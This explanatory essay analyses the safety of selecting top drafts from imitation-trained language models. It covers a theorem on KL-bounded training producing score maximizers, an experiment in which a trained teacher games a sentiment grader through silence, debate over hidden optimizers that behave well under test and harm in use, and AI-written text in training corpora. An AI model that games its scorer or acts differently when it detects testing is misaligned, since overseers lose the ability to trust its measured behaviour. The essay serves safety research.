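The main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computable explanation of people's behaviour and halves an explanation's initial weight for each additional bit in its program. For any explanation of how people act, there is another that adds an instruction to start maximizing some score after a certain event. The two make identical predictions until that event first happens, so no amount of earlier data can separate them.

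If the instruction takes Δ bits, the altered version keeps at least 2^−Δ of the original's weight. The imitator therefore gives some probability to people suddenly becoming maximizers after the event. A system trained to get a high score can make this behaviour certain at a total KL divergence of about Δ bits, and then pursue the score almost as well as possible. In symbols, and up to the choice of units,

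KL ≤ K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ) + d.

Here K of an object is the length of the shortest program that computes it, U is the score, and E is the event. The third term depends on the value v that the system must exceed and on ξ, the probability the imitator gives to the history so far. The constant d covers the code for searching through possible plans.

More training data helps very little. As the data grows, the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The bound also doesn't depend on how safely the people in the data behaved.

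The theorem doesn't show that one-in-a-million selection, with its budget of about 20 bits, is enough to reach a near-perfect maximizer. In most programming languages, 20 bits is only two or three characters, and code for a search procedure is longer than that. The theorem is more relevant to a project that makes a top-millionth choice at each of ten steps, which has a budget of 199 bits. But it gives only an upper limit on the divergence required, and simpler bad behaviour may need much less.

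#### The experiment

Cohen and colleagues tested this with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model trained only to predict text. The model played both a teacher and a student. They trained the teacher to elicit replies from the student that a separate program would rate as positive. They limited the teacher's total KL divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens. One-in-a-million selection, at 13.82 nats, lies between these limits.

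With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student also said nothing, and the program gave each empty reply a neutral rating of 0.5. Breaking off the normal conversation used much of the budget, but staying silent afterwards used very little. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fit more empty replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it also moved towards silence, but less reliably.

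In pairwise comparisons, GPT-3.5 chose the original model's conversation over the 10-nat teacher's 85% of the time and over the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time.

A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to keeping one conversation in about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering a student's remarks with silence. If they are right, the trained teacher was within 10 nats of the model but more than 10 nats from the people the model imitates.

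The result was bad teaching rather than a catastrophe. It confirms only part of the theory, since silence is simple for reasons unrelated to maximizing a score. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that both the model and the training were too weak to test the full theorem. Still, the training found a simple behaviour that people hardly ever show, at a KL divergence well under 20 nats.

#### An imitator that can decline

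Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible explanations of how people behave and gives each action the *lowest* probability that any of them assigns. If even one of these explanations gives an action zero probability, the imitator never takes it. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability.

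If the true explanation is in the set, as it is with high probability, the imitator never makes an action more likely than a person would. A developer who counts requests for help among the draws could then select the top millionth without making any text more than a million times as likely as it would be from a person. The cost bound would then use people's rate of harm instead of the model's.

However, the imitator may lose rare good work along with rare bad work. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), an earlier paper on this design, explains that some events may happen only with the human demonstrator, but none happen only with the imitator. Plausible explanations of human behaviour would probably differ most on original research, so the imitator might ask for help just when the developer wanted a breakthrough. Nobody has found a practical way to build such an imitator, either.

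### The case that imitation is safe

Two of the same researchers, Cohen and Hutter, have also defended plain imitation. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, they point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person. Training pushes an imitator away from such behaviour, so anyone who predicts it should have a careful argument for every step.

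Cohen and Hutter reply to six arguments for the opposite view. One is that a model might adopt the role of a superintelligent AI in a story and then act out the ending. They answer that a human author doesn't know how to take over the world, so an imitation of that author would describe the character's success without including a plan that works. The same reasoning makes a deceptive AI in the tail less threatening, if the model learned about such characters from human fiction.

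Another argument is that optimal behaviour may be simpler to describe than human behaviour, so a model might learn to predict optimal behaviour instead. One reply is that a model has to explain all its data, and a rule under which people act like people in most situations but like perfect optimizers in a few would be oddly complicated. Even the most thorough human effort looks nothing like taking over the world to guarantee success.

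These replies are convincing for a typical draft from a good imitator, but less so for a draft selected from many. An imitator that produces one catastrophic draft in 100 million would pass as human in almost any test, yet one-in-a-million selection could raise the chance of catastrophe to 1%. Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with systems trained to be as competent as possible. When we choose the best of a million drafts, we accept it for its score rather than its resemblance to people, although this doesn't turn the model into a long-term planner.

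#### Could an imitator contain an optimizer?

Alignment researchers also disagree about how a very good imitator would work internally. Some expect that training a powerful enough system on human thought would produce an optimizer that works out how to imitate people. It might have its own goals and imitate people only while that served those goals. One argument is that a full description of a human brain is very complex, so training might more easily produce an agent that infers human behaviour from its knowledge of the world.

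Others reply that language models seem to solve problems by imitating people who solve problems, rather than to imitate people by working out how to imitate them. On this view, each stronger model that still works this way is weak evidence that the change will come later, if at all. Reinforcement learning complicates the evidence, because it rewards correct answers whether or not a person would have written them.

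Cohen and Hutter doubt that an internal optimizer would become dangerous in a model trained only to imitate. It would only need to understand the computation it was part of, and would have no reason to believe that its choices affected the outside world. If its only useful act during training was to approve the output of an honest imitation, training would tend to replace it with something that always approved. They concede that this last point depends on the network's design and isn't conclusive.

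The dispute affects how much a developer can trust a measured rate of harm. Accidental errors should occur about as often in use as in a representative test. But an optimizer that could recognize tests might cause no harm in 300 million test drafts and then cause some in real use. The bound on harm would still hold, but it would be useless to the developer.

### AI-written text in the training data

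In the example with ten non-human texts for every human one, only one research text in 10,000 had a non-human author. That share may once have been too high, but it looks too low for recent text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026 and corrected for detector errors. They estimate that 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The share was 11.6% on the most central websites and 27.5% on the least connected.

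The figures for research papers are higher but harder to interpret. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth et al., 2026) found that, by the end of 2025, 89% of open-access biomedical papers had an excess of words that language models favour. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) used a detector and flagged 11.3% of articles from March 2025. The two studies cover different dates and journals, and their methods count different things.

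Most of these papers probably still had human authors in the sense that matters here, because a researcher who has a model correct their English is still the source of the ideas. Gray (2025) notes in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* that readers and reviewers can struggle to identify text that a model revised or translated, as well as text that it mostly wrote. Detectors may also become less reliable over time. In *MELD* (2026), the share of AI preprints on arXiv that were flagged fell from 47% in January 2026 to 30% in June, which could mean that authors used AI less or that the detector missed more of it.

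Acknowledgements are more informative about who did the research, although they depend on authors' honesty. *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* (Abrishami, 2026) reports that the share rose from 4% in April to 25% in August, when 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research itself. Fully automated papers, with no human researcher, are also cheap. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) cites an estimated cost of $15 per paper, or $15 million for a million papers.

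If AI systems wrote 6% of the papers in a corpus, and their papers cleared the one-in-a-million bar as rarely as human ones, they would also make up 6% of the papers above it. If one in 10,000 AI papers cleared it instead, they would outnumber the human papers above it by about six to one. Cohen and Hutter's point about fictional AI characters would also be somewhat weaker, because a model trained on this corpus would imitate real AI systems as well as people's stories about them.

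Developers can avoid most of this by training only on text from before 2022. The model would then know nothing of recent research, which is a serious loss if it is meant to make discoveries. Filtering newer text with a detector would keep some of that knowledge, but under 20 bits of selection, AI papers could dominate the results even if the detector missed only a small share of them.

### When an ordinary draft is already exceptional

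Calling a draft one in a million also becomes ambiguous when a model is better than most researchers. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* describes an open letter of September 2026 in which 25 leading mathematicians respond to AI systems' success on major mathematical problems. The signatories object that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, and the same objection applies to any grader that counts solved problems. Reports of such successes omit the number of failed attempts, so they don't show how good a single unselected draft is. But on some mathematical tasks, an ordinary draft from a leading model is probably better than most researchers could manage.

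Suppose a model's average draft is as good as the work of a one-in-100 researcher, and that quality is normally distributed with the same spread for the model as for people. The human one-in-a-million threshold is 4.75 standard deviations above the human average, but only 2.43 above the model's. About one in 130 of the model's drafts reaches it, so selecting one takes about 7 bits instead of 20.

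The top millionth of the model's drafts begins 7.08 standard deviations above the human average. Only about one person in 1.4 trillion would be that good, and only about a twelfth that many people have ever been born. A developer who selects one draft in a million from this model is therefore asking for work better than any human has produced.

A model like this needs much less selection to match a one-in-a-million researcher. The multiplier on hidden harm is then about 130 instead of a million, so a developer who tolerates a 1% risk could accept a base rate as high as one harmful draft in 13,000. But the developer would have to establish this rate for the model itself, because its ordinary drafts would no longer be a sample of ordinary human work.
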